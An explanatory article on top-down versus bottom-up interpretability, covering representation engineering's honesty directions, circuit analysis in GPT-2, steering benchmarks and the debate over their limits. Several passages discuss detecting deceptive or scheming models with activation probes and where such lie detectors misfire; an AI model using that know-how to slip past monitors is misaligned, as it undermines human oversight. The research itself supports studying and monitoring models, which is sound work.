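# Top-down and bottom-up interpretability: the distinction drawn by representation engineering

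## What "top-down" and "bottom-up" mean in the 2023 paper

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Engineers design the training procedure, but training sets the network's billions of weights, and nobody specifies how the finished network processes its input. Interpretability research tries to work this out by examining the network's internals as well as its outputs.

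In *Representation Engineering* (October 2023), Zou, Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and several universities proposed dividing interpretability research into "bottom-up" work, which starts from neurons and circuits, and "top-down" work, which starts from patterns of activity spread across many neurons. They called their own top-down programme representation engineering, or RepE.

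### What there is to look at

A language model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers that each add to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for each layer, which in words is: new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

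The attention output comes from several attention heads working in parallel. Each head computes how much attention to give each token so far, and brings information from the positions that get the most attention to the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. Its inner units, called neurons, each take a weighted sum of the incoming numbers and pass it through a simple nonlinear function. The numbers that heads, neurons and layers compute are called activations, and they change with every input, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed once training ends.

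Researchers can sometimes interpret a single neuron, which might respond to the word "blue" and little else. But many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, so researchers often look for directions instead. A direction is a vector in the space of activations. To measure how far an activation vector points along it, researchers multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products. If the direction stands for "blue", the result serves as the strength of "blue" at that point in the text. A single neuron is the special case of a direction with a one in one place and zeros everywhere else. The idea that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since there are known counterexamples.

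A circuit is the part of a model's computational graph that carries out some identifiable job. The graph's nodes are the model's components, and its edges are the flow of information between them.

### A circuit for names and a direction for honesty

The best-known circuit in a language model is in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI with twelve layers of twelve heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how it does so in *Interpretability in the Wild*. GPT-2 small does this reliably, scoring the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

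A simple procedure is enough for the task: find the names so far, drop any name that occurs twice, output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found heads that correspond to each step:

- Duplicate token heads are active at the second "John". They register that the name has occurred before, and where.
- S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it lowers the attention that later heads pay to "John".
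- Name mover heads, with "John" suppressed, attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output. Their technique, path patching, runs the model on the original sentence but replaces the signal from one head to a chosen later component with the signal that head would send if the sentence contained three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" falls sharply, the connection matters. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. To test it, they replaced the output of everything outside the circuit with its average over sentences with random names. This average preserves the grammar but removes the information about who is who. The circuit alone kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name.

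The score is good, but the account is incomplete. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name mover heads at once, performance fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. A deliberate search also found sets of heads whose removal hurt the circuit and the full model to very different degrees, and the role of the MLPs remained unexplained. The circuit did help predict when the model would make mistakes. If duplication is the cue, mentioning Mary a second time should confuse the model, and in such sentences GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Researchers still use the task as a test case, including in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which studies where the same model goes wrong.

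In their honesty experiment, by contrast, Zou and colleagues instructed chat models to be either honest or dishonest, recorded the activations, and used the contrast to derive a direction for each layer that tracks honesty. On held-out examples, a score along these directions distinguished the honest condition from the dishonest one with over 90% accuracy. When they subtracted the directions from the activations, a model that had been answering truthfully began to lie, and when they added them, a model instructed to lie told the truth again.

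The direction in that result spans all the activations in a layer and doesn't identify a particular head or neuron. Researchers can use it without knowing which components compute it or what later layers do with it. The GPT-2 circuit, by contrast, shows in detail which components are involved and how they connect, but only for one narrow kind of sentence.

The 2023 paper uses "representation engineering" broadly, to include reading a representation without changing it. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 130 papers, reserves the term for methods that change representations to control behaviour.

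### The distinction, row by row

In an appendix, Zou and colleagues list what they associate with each approach. Lightly reworded, the list runs as follows.

| Bottom-up | Top-down |
|---|---|
| Composition | Decomposition |
| Small chunks | Big chunks |
| Neuron, circuit or mechanism | Representation |
| Brain and neurobiology | Mind and psychology |
| Mechanistic explanation | Functional explanation |
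| Find small subsystems, join them to solve a larger problem, repeat | Split a large problem into smaller ones by finding subsystems, repeat |
| Microscopic | Macroscopic |

Composition and decomposition describe the order in which researchers work. A bottom-up researcher explains a behaviour by putting together parts, such as name mover and S-inhibition heads. A top-down researcher starts with the whole phenomenon, such as lying, and divides it as far as is useful. The long row about subsystems gives the same idea as a procedure.

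Chunk size and the contrast between microscopic and macroscopic both concern scale. A researcher might study one attention head at one position in a sentence, or a pattern across an entire layer. The row contrasting neurons and circuits with representations specifies the unit of analysis. It matches the paper's definition of RepE, which places representations at the centre instead of neurons or circuits. The row about brain and mind is an analogy. Researchers can study memory through synapses or through what people remember and forget, and psychologists can learn a lot about it without studying synapses.

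A mechanistic explanation identifies parts and shows how their interaction produces the behaviour, while a functional explanation describes the role an internal state plays. In this case, the functional explanation is that a certain pattern accompanies lying, and changing that pattern changes whether the model lies.

The word "associations" in the column headings is accurate, because these traits do not always occur together. Wang and colleagues' project was bottom-up, but it involved a good deal of decomposition. They traced their circuit backwards from the output, described the task as a three-step procedure, and matched the steps to heads. The work on the honesty direction was top-down but involved hardly any decomposition, since it started with one concept and produced one direction. The two projects differ mainly in their unit of analysis, which is heads and their connections in the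 first and a layer-wide pattern in the second.

Later papers emphasise different parts of the distinction. *UniCog* (2026) follows the 2023 division but describes top-down work as starting from observable behaviour, so it also counts saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that influence an output, as top-down. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same two words for a split inside mechanistic interpretability, so even an entirely circuit-based project can be top-down. In top-down work, researchers propose candidate algorithms and then try to align them with the network, while in bottom-up work they isolate a circuit before interpreting its components.

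### Where the framing comes from

Zou and colleagues took their contrast from a 2021 article on cognitive neuroscience by the philosopher David Barack and the neurologist John Krakauer, which compares two views of how brains produce thought. The Sherringtonian view is named after Charles Sherrington, who explained reflexes by working out which nerve cells act on which. It explains cognition in the same way, in terms of specific neurons that transform signals and pass them along specific connections. The Hopfieldian view is named after John Hopfield, who showed in the 1980s how a network of simple units can compute collectively. It describes cognition as movement within representational spaces, or transformation from one such space to another, and holds that whole populations of neurons realise these spaces.

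"Space" has a fairly literal meaning here. Each neuron's firing rate is one coordinate, so the population's activity at any instant is a point, and over time the point traces a path.

The same experiment can illustrate both views. A monkey watches a cloud of dots, some drifting together and the rest moving at random, and moves its eyes to indicate the direction of the drift. In the Sherringtonian account, motion-sensitive neurons in one visual area send signals to neurons in the parietal cortex, which add up the evidence until it crosses a threshold and the eyes move. The Hopfieldian points out that many of those parietal neurons do not add up evidence individually, and that the accumulation becomes visible when one combines their activity. In recordings from the prefrontal cortex during a similar task, the population's state follows a path through a space with one axis for the strength of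 the motion and another for the choice. A different sample of neurons from the same population would give the same path, so on this view the explanation lies in the path rather than in the individual cells.

Sherringtonians and Hopfieldians both accept that neurons and representational spaces exist, but they disagree about which explains cognition directly. A Sherringtonian thinks the connections between neurons do. A Hopfieldian thinks neurons and their connections explain a thought indirectly, in the same way that a thrower's arm explains why a window broke. The arm explains the ball's speed, which explains the break, and the neurons explain the representational space, which explains the thought.

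It would be easy to take this for a contrast between software and hardware, and the paper's opening diagram rules that out. The diagram uses two of the levels of analysis that the vision scientist David Marr distinguished. (Marr's remaining level, the computational one, concerns what problem a system solves and why.) The algorithmic level covers the variables a system keeps track of and the operations it performs on them. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry those operations out, or, in an artificial network, the actual components. Each approach has an entry at both levels:

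| | Bottom-up | Top-down |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic level | Signals passed from one node to the next | Spaces in which representations lie and move |
| Implementational level | Particular neurons and the wiring between them | Activity of whole populations of neurons |

The two examples fit this grid. The GPT-2 circuit has an algorithm (find the names, drop the duplicate, output the rest) and particular heads that implement it. The honesty work has a space with an axis from dishonest to honest, implemented by the activations of an entire layer. The label "top-down" is therefore slightly misleading, since it suggests a single hierarchy with representations above circuits, while the diagram shows two hierarchies side by side. The appendix table, with its small and big chunks, is closer to a single hierarchy. Zou and colleagues use both pictures and do not say how they fit together. The neuroscience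 vocabulary remains in use, and *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) aligns circuit work with the Sherringtonian view.

Zou and colleagues also wrote that the Hopfieldian view had no analogue in machine learning at the time. That may be fair for a research programme under that name, but the methods had clear precursors, which they discuss. Researchers had known since 2013 that adding and subtracting word vectors captures relations between meanings, and had spent years training linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the input from activations. In August 2023, Alex Turner and colleagues published activation addition, which steers a model by adding the difference between its activations on contrasting prompts.

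### The advice to work from both ends

Neuroscientists were still debating the Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views when Zou and colleagues borrowed the distinction. The Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference in August 2023 held a workshop called *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations*, with Barack and Krakauer among the speakers. It left open whether the two views would merge, the Hopfieldian view would absorb the other, or both would survive as complementary perspectives. The organisers also noted that Hopfieldian work had yet to incorporate the circuit mechanisms that give rise to representational spaces. The honesty experiment has the same gap, because it found a direction but did not investigate how that direction arises.

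In a heading in their appendix, Zou and colleagues call mechanisms "flawed for understanding complex systems", largely because complex systems have properties that none of their parts has. But they conclude that the field should have both mechanistic interpretability and representation reading, because building only from the bottom up is inadequate and researchers must look from the top down as well. They borrow the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's image of building staircases between the bottom level and the top. They also insist that representation engineering is a field in its own right, no more applied mechanistic interpretability than biology is applied chemistry, though the two can overlap. They do not say how to build the staircase or how much effort each end deserves in the meantime.

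## How concepts are read and changed, and how well it works

Zou and colleagues found the honesty direction with a method they call linear artificial tomography (LAT), by analogy with brain scanning. LAT usually needs 5 to 128 example texts.

### Finding a direction

The method starts with prompts that make the model process the concept. For a concept such as truthfulness, the prompt contains a text and an instruction to consider how truthful the text is, and it ends just before the model would answer. For a behavior such as lying, the method uses two prompts with the same question and answer but opposite instructions, as in the honesty experiment.

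Researchers then run the model and record its activations at a chosen layer. For a concept, they use the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. For a behaviour, they use those at every token of the response, since the model has to stay honest or dishonest throughout.

Next they subtract one member of each pair from the other. Two prompts about the same statement share a topic, a length and most of their wording, so if the pairs are well matched, the difference mainly reflects the concept. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the direction along which these differences vary most. This direction, the first principal component, is the reading vector v. The score of a new text x is Rep(M, x)·v, which measures how far Rep(M, x), the activation vector of model M on x, points along v.

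For behaviours, Zou and colleagues flip the sign of every other difference before running PCA. They do this because PCA begins by subtracting the average. If every difference pointed from dishonest to honest, that average would be roughly the direction they were looking for, and PCA would remove it.

A model with only two activations shows how this works. The numbers are invented.

| | Honest prompt | Dishonest prompt | Difference |
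|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | (12, 11) | (7, 1) | (5, 10) |
| Statement 2 | (13, 7) | (2, 5) | (11, 2) |

Flipping the second difference gives (−11, −2). The average of (5, 10) and (−11, −2) is (−3, 4), and subtracting it leaves (8, 6) and (−8, −6). Both lie on one line, so v, scaled to length one, is (0.8, 0.6). The honest activations score 16.2 and 14.6, and the dishonest ones score 6.2 and 4.6. A new text with activations (5, 5) scores 7, on the dishonest side. Without the flip, PCA would have returned (−0.6, 0.8), which is at right angles to v, and the scores would not have separated honest from dishonest.

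PCA doesn't determine which end of the line represents honesty, since (−0.8, −0.6) fits as well as (0.8, 0.6). Researchers need a few labelled examples to fix the sign, and they use the same examples to choose the layer.

### Changing the activations

The simplest form of control adds a multiple of v to the activations while the model runs. In the example, adding 10v to (5, 5) gives (13, 11), which scores 17, well into honest territory. Subtracting v pushes the other way. To remove the concept instead, researchers project it out:

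R′ = R − (R·v / ‖v‖²) v

Here R is the original activation vector and ‖v‖ is the length of v. For (5, 5) this gives (−0.6, 0.8), which scores zero. The part of R at right angles to v does not change.

A reading vector pushes every input in the same direction, which Zou and colleagues regarded as a weakness. Their alternative, the contrast vector, depends on the input. The model processes each input under two opposing prompts, such as one asking for a truthful answer and one for an untruthful answer. The difference between the two sets of activations is the vector to add. Because a change at one layer alters all the later ones, the procedure starts at the earliest layer and recomputes the contrast as it moves up. This takes more than three times the usual computation for every answer.

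Low-rank representation adaptation, or LoRRA, moves that extra computation into training. It attaches small trainable matrices to the model's attention weights and trains them to bring the activations on an ordinary prompt close to the original activations plus a multiple of the contrast vector and, optionally, a multiple of the reading vector. The matrices can then be merged into the model, which runs at its normal speed.

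### The TruthfulQA results

The main results of 2023 came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to provoke common misconceptions. Zou and colleagues used the version in which the model has to pick the one true answer from several options. They tested LLaMA-2-Chat, a family of open models Meta released that year, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights.

Standard scoring picks whichever answer the model considers most probable as text. As a second baseline, they prompted the model to describe how truthful each answer was, using seven set phrases that they converted to numbers. LAT scored each answer along a truthfulness direction. They extracted this direction from three different sources: fifty questions from a science exam dataset, five examples that the 13B model wrote itself, and six sample questions that come with TruthfulQA, each paired with a false answer. The percentages of correct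 answers were:

| Method | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scoring | 31.0 | 35.9 | 29.9 |
| Asking for a rating | 32.2 | 50.3 | 59.2 |
| LAT, science questions | 55.0 | 49.6 | 65.9 |
| LAT, examples written by the 13B model | 58.9 | 53.1 | 69.8 |
| LAT, TruthfulQA sample questions | 58.2 | 54.2 | 69.8 |

Zou and colleagues concluded that the models have a consistent internal concept of truth, and that the low standard scores come largely from dishonesty, meaning that a model gives answers that conflict with that concept. The 7B results are the best evidence for this, because asking the model barely helped and reading its activations helped a lot. At 70B, though, asking closed about three quarters of the gap between standard scoring and the best LAT result, and at 13B, LAT with the science questions did no better than asking. Standard scoring may just be a poor test of whether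 a model can distinguish true answers from false ones, since a familiar misconception is probable text whether or not the model "believes" it.

The control experiments used "Give a truthful answer" and its opposite as the contrasting prompts, with training texts from a general instruction dataset unrelated to TruthfulQA. The 13B model's accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 35.9% to 42.4% with the reading vector, 47.5% with LoRRA and 54.0% with contrast vectors. Prompting the model to be more truthful had not raised the standard score. LoRRA also had modest effects in a benchmark of text-based games, where training the 13B model against immorality and power-seeking lowered its immorality score from 96.6 to 92.4 and its power score from 105.4 to 99.9, with no loss of game reward.

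### Whether the model uses the direction

High reading accuracy only shows that a direction correlates with a concept. The model might compute something that happens to track honesty and never use it. Zou and colleagues therefore set out four kinds of test:

- Correlation: the score along the direction predicts the concept, ideally on new kinds of data too.
- Manipulation: strengthening or suppressing the direction changes behaviour, which shows a causal effect.
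- Termination: removing the direction damages performance, which suggests that the model needs it.
- Recovery: after removing the concept entirely, putting the direction back restores performance, which suggests that the direction is sufficient.

*Representation Engineering* ran every test except recovery on utility, roughly how pleasant a situation is for the person in it. The tests used LLaMA-2-Chat-13B and pairs of short scenarios, one better than the other. The paper compared five ways of finding a direction: subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", PCA, sorting activations into two clusters and joining the centres, taking the difference between the average activations of good and bad scenarios, and training a logistic regression classifier, which is an ordinary linear probe. For the manipulation test, the model continued 250 scenarios cut off in the middle, once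 with the direction added and once with it subtracted, and a sentiment classifier checked which continuation was more positive.

Logistic regression classified best but had little or no effect on what the model wrote. The "Love" minus "Hate" direction classified and steered well, but removing it had almost no effect. PCA and clustering had substantial effects in all three tests, and the difference of means did best overall.

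The best classifier for a concept can be a poor direction for steering. Suppose one activation carries the concept plus noise, and another carries only the same noise. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first to cancel the noise, so its weights are (1, −1). But when the concept changes, only the first activation moves, so the direction to steer along is (1, 0). Steering along the classifier's weights also changes the second activation, which has nothing to do with the concept. The difference of means recovers (1, 0) directly.

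### The linear-probe objection

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in *On Scott Alexander’s description of Representation Engineering*, argued that admirers of the 2023 results were overstating them. Greenblatt thought LAT was most naturally compared with a linear probe, which researchers had used for years, and in the utility experiment a probe reads the concept just as well. Taking the difference of two class averages was also a known technique.

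Zou and colleagues said LAT has the advantage of needing no labels to find its direction. Greenblatt replied that someone still has to build a dataset in which the concept is the main thing that varies, which in practice is much like labelling it. A failure that Zou and colleagues report supports this. On ordinary question-answering benchmarks, LAT on average beat prompts containing the same number of worked examples, but a small fraction of runs did much worse because the random sample of texts also varied in some superficial way and PCA picked up that variation.

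Greenblatt pointed out that the obvious alternative for controlling a model is to fine-tune it on examples of good behaviour, and that Zou and colleagues do not appear to have compared their method with it.

The best argument for reading concepts with representation engineering is that if adding a direction changes the model's behaviour, the model is more likely to use that direction. Researchers can therefore trust its readings more than those of a probe that only correlates with the concept. The utility experiment supports this, since the most accurate direction was the only one that hardly affected the output. Greenblatt expected at most a moderate benefit for reading, and saw no case where an ordinary probe read badly and the new method clearly read well.

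Successful steering shows that a direction affects the model's output, but finding out exactly what the direction represents takes other tests. Greenblatt suggested that adding a dishonesty direction might make the model treat the preceding text as containing lies and continue in the same way, much as it would after a prompt full of false answers. A detector built on that direction would then pick up lying in the text, rather than the model being about to lie. Zou and colleagues saw signs of this ambiguity. Their lie detector also reacted when a model merely discussed the consequences of lying, and their immorality detector reacted to the words "use the gun" in harmless passages.

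Greenblatt still welcomed the framing, agreed that top-down techniques could be highly useful, and thought it plausible that simple classifiers on activations would catch bad behaviour that other methods miss.

### Comparisons since 2023

Later work has mostly favoured the difference of means over PCA. In their survey, Wehner and colleagues found seven papers that compared ways of turning contrasting activations into a direction, and the difference of means steered best in six of them. Probe weights tended to come next, with PCA further behind. They also concluded that representation engineering tends to control behaviour better than prompting or fine-tuning, but warned that the field lacks unbiased comparisons. Many of the results they collected come from papers that introduce a new method and report that it performs best.

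*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the approaches on equal terms, and representation engineering did much worse. The benchmark covers 500 concepts and two tasks: detecting a concept in text, and steering a model to include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model grades each steered answer from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so an answer that gets zero on any of them gets zero overall.

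AxBench also included sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained without labels to represent activations using a few features from a very large dictionary. Each feature has its own direction, which researchers can use for steering. Simple supervised directions, such as the difference of means, were best at detection. Prompting was best at steering, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs were not competitive on either task. LAT also did poorly, but the AxBench version pairs activations at random instead of matching two versions of the same text, so its score is weak evidence of how well the procedure in the honesty experiment works.

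Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) defended SAEs in *Steering LLMs?*. They suspected that the features were better than their labels, which a language model had written. They matched features to the tags that users give their posts on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, kept the 50 best matches per site, and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. On several sites, the SAEs then roughly matched the benchmark's figure for LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that uses few computing resources.

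This result supports the features more than the method. Choosing the 50 best matches shows that some SAE features steer well, but a user who wants a particular concept may not find it among them. The selection also relies on labelled data, which removes much of the appeal of an unsupervised method. Prompting still did better, partly because the simpler labels improved it too. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and see its value mainly in research, where it can confirm what a feature stands for. Christopher Potts, one of the researchers behind AxBench, responded with a song. In the notes to its lyrics, *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), Potts restates that no method working on a model's internals beat prompting at the basic steering task.

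In the broadest comparison so far, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026), Yang, Jiang and colleagues tested 23 methods on two sizes of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. They measured side effects on knowledge, mathematics, bias and refusals, among other things. The table gives some of their results for the 9B model on English prompts, as changes from the unsteered model on the same 0-to-2 scales.

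| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Linear probe | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| LAT | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| SAE | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

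A-PSR, a recent activation steering method, learns a direction at every layer and a gate that sets the direction's strength for each token. It beats prompting on the older benchmark's overall score. But when Yang and colleagues averaged eleven kinds of side effect, no steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also doing more harm. To check whether this depended on weighting all eleven equally, they drew a million random sets of weights, and for the 9B model the result held in 99.9% of them. When they drew weights that concentrated on a few side effects, it held in 92%.

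These benchmarks test whether a model mentions something, which is about the easiest thing to request in a prompt. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) introduces a steering method that also loses to prompting on AxBench, but beats it on TruthfulQA and on tests of personality and emotion for all three models in the study. This fits the 2023 finding that asking LLaMA-2 to be truthful did not raise its score. Steering seems most useful for tasks where a model does not respond well to prompting.

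### How reliable steering is

Even where steering works on average, it can depend heavily on the training examples. Yang and colleagues rebuilt each method from five different sets of 24 examples per concept. On the 2B model, the difference of means gained 0.03 points overall, which was smaller than the typical spread of 0.04 between training sets. LAT gained 0.004, with a spread of 0.05. On the 9B model, the difference of means gained 0.21 with the same small sets. They also switched from English prompts to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Most methods still got the concept into the answer, but relevance usually suffered more than it had in English.

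Researchers can get some warning of this before they steer a model. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) tests two properties of the training activations as predictors of success: how cleanly the positive and negative examples separate, and how closely the individual differences line up with the steering vector. It measures alignment by average cosine similarity, which is 1 when all the differences point the same way and near 0 when they share no common direction. In the invented example above, it is 0.89. The study found that such properties correlate significantly with how well steering works. A low average similarity suggests that the examples do not share a single direction, so adding the average difference is unlikely to work for all of them.

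## The arguments for starting from representations, and the replies

The experiments described so far show that concept directions are often useful, but not that researchers should start from them instead of from circuits. The case for doing so rests on general arguments about the nature of neural networks. Its advocates have become bolder over time. In 2023, Zou and colleagues wanted both top-down and mechanistic work, and Zou (2024), in the talk *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability*, still thought combining them could be interesting. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, would scale down mechanistic work and plan on the assumption that it will fail. Dan Hendrycks is also the last author of the 2023 paper.

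### Emergence

A neural network has a huge number of parts with many weak, nonlinear connections between them. Systems like this tend to have regularities that nobody would guess from examining one part. According to this argument, researchers should therefore look for rules at the level where the regularities appear, which for neural networks is supposed to be representations.

Zou's main example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a given amount of gas. Anyone can use it to predict what the gas will do without tracking individual molecules. Zou says that statistical mechanics "protects" the law by explaining why the molecular details don't matter. Another example is the rule that a word's rank predicts its frequency in nearly every language. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that meteorologists don't trace air molecules and that few psychologists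 explain behaviour neuron by neuron.

A mechanistic researcher can accept all of this. Attention heads are already a much higher level of description than individual weights, and the three-step account of how GPT-2 completes a sentence with "Mary" is higher still. The examples show that some higher level is worth studying, but not that concept directions are the right one. The word-frequency rule is a reason for caution, because it is a real emergent law of text but almost no help in predicting the next word of a particular sentence.

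Pressure, volume and temperature are good variables because, once you know them, other facts about the molecules hardly matter. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, proposed a general test based on this idea in a comment on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 dialogue by Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues. The test is whether a small set of variables determines the outcome almost exactly, so that researchers can ignore everything else. Nobody has shown that a concept direction passes. The 2023 detector reacted to mere discussion of lying, so a reading along the honesty direction does not settle whether a model is about to lie.

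Interpretability also has no counterpart to statistical mechanics, a bottom-up theory that derives the gas law from the behaviour of molecules. Scientists knew the gas law before they could derive it, which supports the top-down camp by showing that starting at the top can work. But their confidence that they could safely keep working at that level came from the derivation.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, draws the opposite conclusion from biology. Potts argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than organisms, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and biologists have not given up on understanding organisms.

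### Redundancy

If a circuit explanation of a task is right, removing the circuit's components should stop the network from doing that task. But in 2016, researchers removed entire layers from ResNets, and the networks still performed surprisingly well. ResNets are image-recognition networks in which each layer adds to a running total, as in a language model. Later work found similar robustness in language models. Zou and colleagues called these findings "incompatible with a purely circuit-based account of cognition", and Hendrycks and Hiscott also treat them as a strong argument for representation engineering.

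One of the studies that Zou and colleagues cite, *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), is more favorable to circuits than that conclusion suggests. When the researchers disabled one attention layer in a language model, another layer compensated. They also found that late MLP layers lower the score of the model's top-ranked token. Disabling a layer affected only a few of the layers after it. The components that compensate can therefore be identified, and this is the kind of behavior circuit researchers study. Similarly, Wang and colleagues identified the backup heads that took over in GPT-2 and included them in the circuit.

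Redundancy refutes the idea that each job belongs to one component, but a model with backup components still has mechanisms to study. Redundancy does make them harder to study, because a researcher who disables an attention head and sees no effect can't conclude that the head was idle. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this problem in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They also acknowledge that circuits often describe a model's average behaviour well but its behaviour on single inputs poorly.

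Layers also correct each other in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in seven families of open models. In five of them, each layer's addition tends to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. Layers further apart don't show this opposition. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction roughly in proportion. Models learn this pattern during training. In OLMo 7B, which has public training checkpoints, it was missing 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%. Patrawala and colleagues interpret it as each layer adding candidate features and the next removing the unsuitable ones. GPT-2 doesn't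 show the pattern, so its backup heads need a different explanation.

This finding is also a problem for representation engineering, because the robustness that supposedly favours representations makes them harder to control. When researchers add a vector at one layer, the next layer may partly undo it. Patrawala and colleagues suggest this as a reason why steering often needs such extreme amplification.

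Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at Apollo Research, gives another reason to doubt how much the robustness shows. In a thought experiment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, he suggests that destroying 95% of GPT-4's circuits might not change its output very much, because the remaining 5% could still predict most common tokens roughly right. A model can therefore look intact on average after losing most of its rarer abilities.

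### Compression and edge cases

The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind. Hendrycks and Hiscott think no explanation that short could be faithful to the model. If one could, they argue, the model itself could probably be far smaller. Researchers can describe a model's main features, but this leaves out the many unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and the risks often lie in those cases.

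This is a good argument against explaining a whole model in a paragraph, but it is weaker against explaining one behaviour at a time, or against a long explanation that people consult in pieces, as programmers do with large software. The important question is how much an explanation can leave out and still be useful, and the 2023 dialogue is largely about that. In it, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, defended mechanistic work against Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris.

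Researchers test an explanation of a component by replacing the component with the behavior described in the explanation and measuring how much of the model's performance survives. Replacing the component with its average output counts as 0%, and leaving it alone counts as 100%. Nanda's best example was a head in GPT-2 small that stops the model from repeating words at the wrong moment. Restricting the head to roughly that job preserved 77% of its contribution, and restricting it to a more specific explanation preserved 30–40%.

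Greenblatt wanted explanations to recover about 99% of a large model's performance at predicting text. Most text prediction is grammar and common phrases, so even GPT-2 small achieves most of GPT-4's performance on this measure. The sceptics roughly estimate that losing 2% would turn GPT-4 into GPT-3.5. An explanation that recovered 90% might cover only what much weaker models can also do, and miss every ability that makes the stronger model worth worrying about.

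Nanda found this compelling but didn't accept the threshold. He thought the important differences between two models probably lie in a few places where one gets something right and the other doesn't, and that explaining those places could be valuable even if the total explained was low. He agreed that certifying a model as safe by listing all its features would take something like 99.9%. The sceptics thought mechanistic work might produce strong evidence that a model is scheming (pursuing hidden aims while appearing cooperative), but they doubted that it could ever provide much reassurance that a model isn't.

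That asymmetry and the problem with edge cases apply to directions too. At each layer, the 13B version of LLaMA-2 has an activation vector of 5,120 numbers for each token, and LAT reduces it to one score, a far more severe compression than any circuit diagram. The honesty detector is a little over 90% accurate, which is impressive for such a simple method but far below Greenblatt's standard. Nanda expected deception to split into many smaller, subtler features that blend into the model's general understanding of people. If so, a single direction would capture what the training examples had in common and could miss an unusual kind of deception.

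A defender can reply that a monitor only has to raise an alarm often enough to be useful, even if it doesn't explain the model, and that researchers can measure its error rate. Greenblatt and Shlegeris were sympathetic to this. When the conversation turned to watching for neurons associated with murder and deception, the sceptics advised training an ordinary probe, and Nanda agreed that this was the obvious first thing to try. But this argument supports using simple monitors and gives no reason to think that directions are free from the limits of compression.

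### The track record

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from experience. They go through methods that caused excitement and then disappointed:

- Feature visualisation generates images that strongly activate a neuron. Some neurons seemed to detect whiskers and the like, but many respond to several unrelated things, and typical images are hard to interpret.
- Some saliency maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values, so they could hardly have been showing what the network had learned.
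- In the language model BERT, a neuron's favourite sentences seemed to share a theme. With sentences from another dataset, the theme disappeared.
- In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, months of work produced only a partial account of one narrow skill.

They add sparse autoencoders, which Google DeepMind had just made a lower priority, and conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent".

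The list mixes different kinds of research. Saliency maps don't identify circuits, and Zou and colleagues discussed them separately from mechanistic interpretability in 2023. The BERT result is a fair objection, but directions have the same weakness, since LAT sometimes picks up a superficial feature of its examples and steering results vary from one training set to another.

Chinchilla is the most relevant case, and the study itself, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), is more positive than the summary. The task was to give the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question when the model can already identify the text of that answer. Existing methods worked at this size without much trouble and identified a small set of heads and MLPs that matter. Some of the heads seemed to use a feature for "the Nth item in a list", but when the researchers replaced the usual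 A, B, C and D with random labels, this explanation accounted for only part of what the heads did. The months of labour are the part of the objection most likely to weaken over time, since Barez and colleagues now count automated interpretability among the field's six main orientations.

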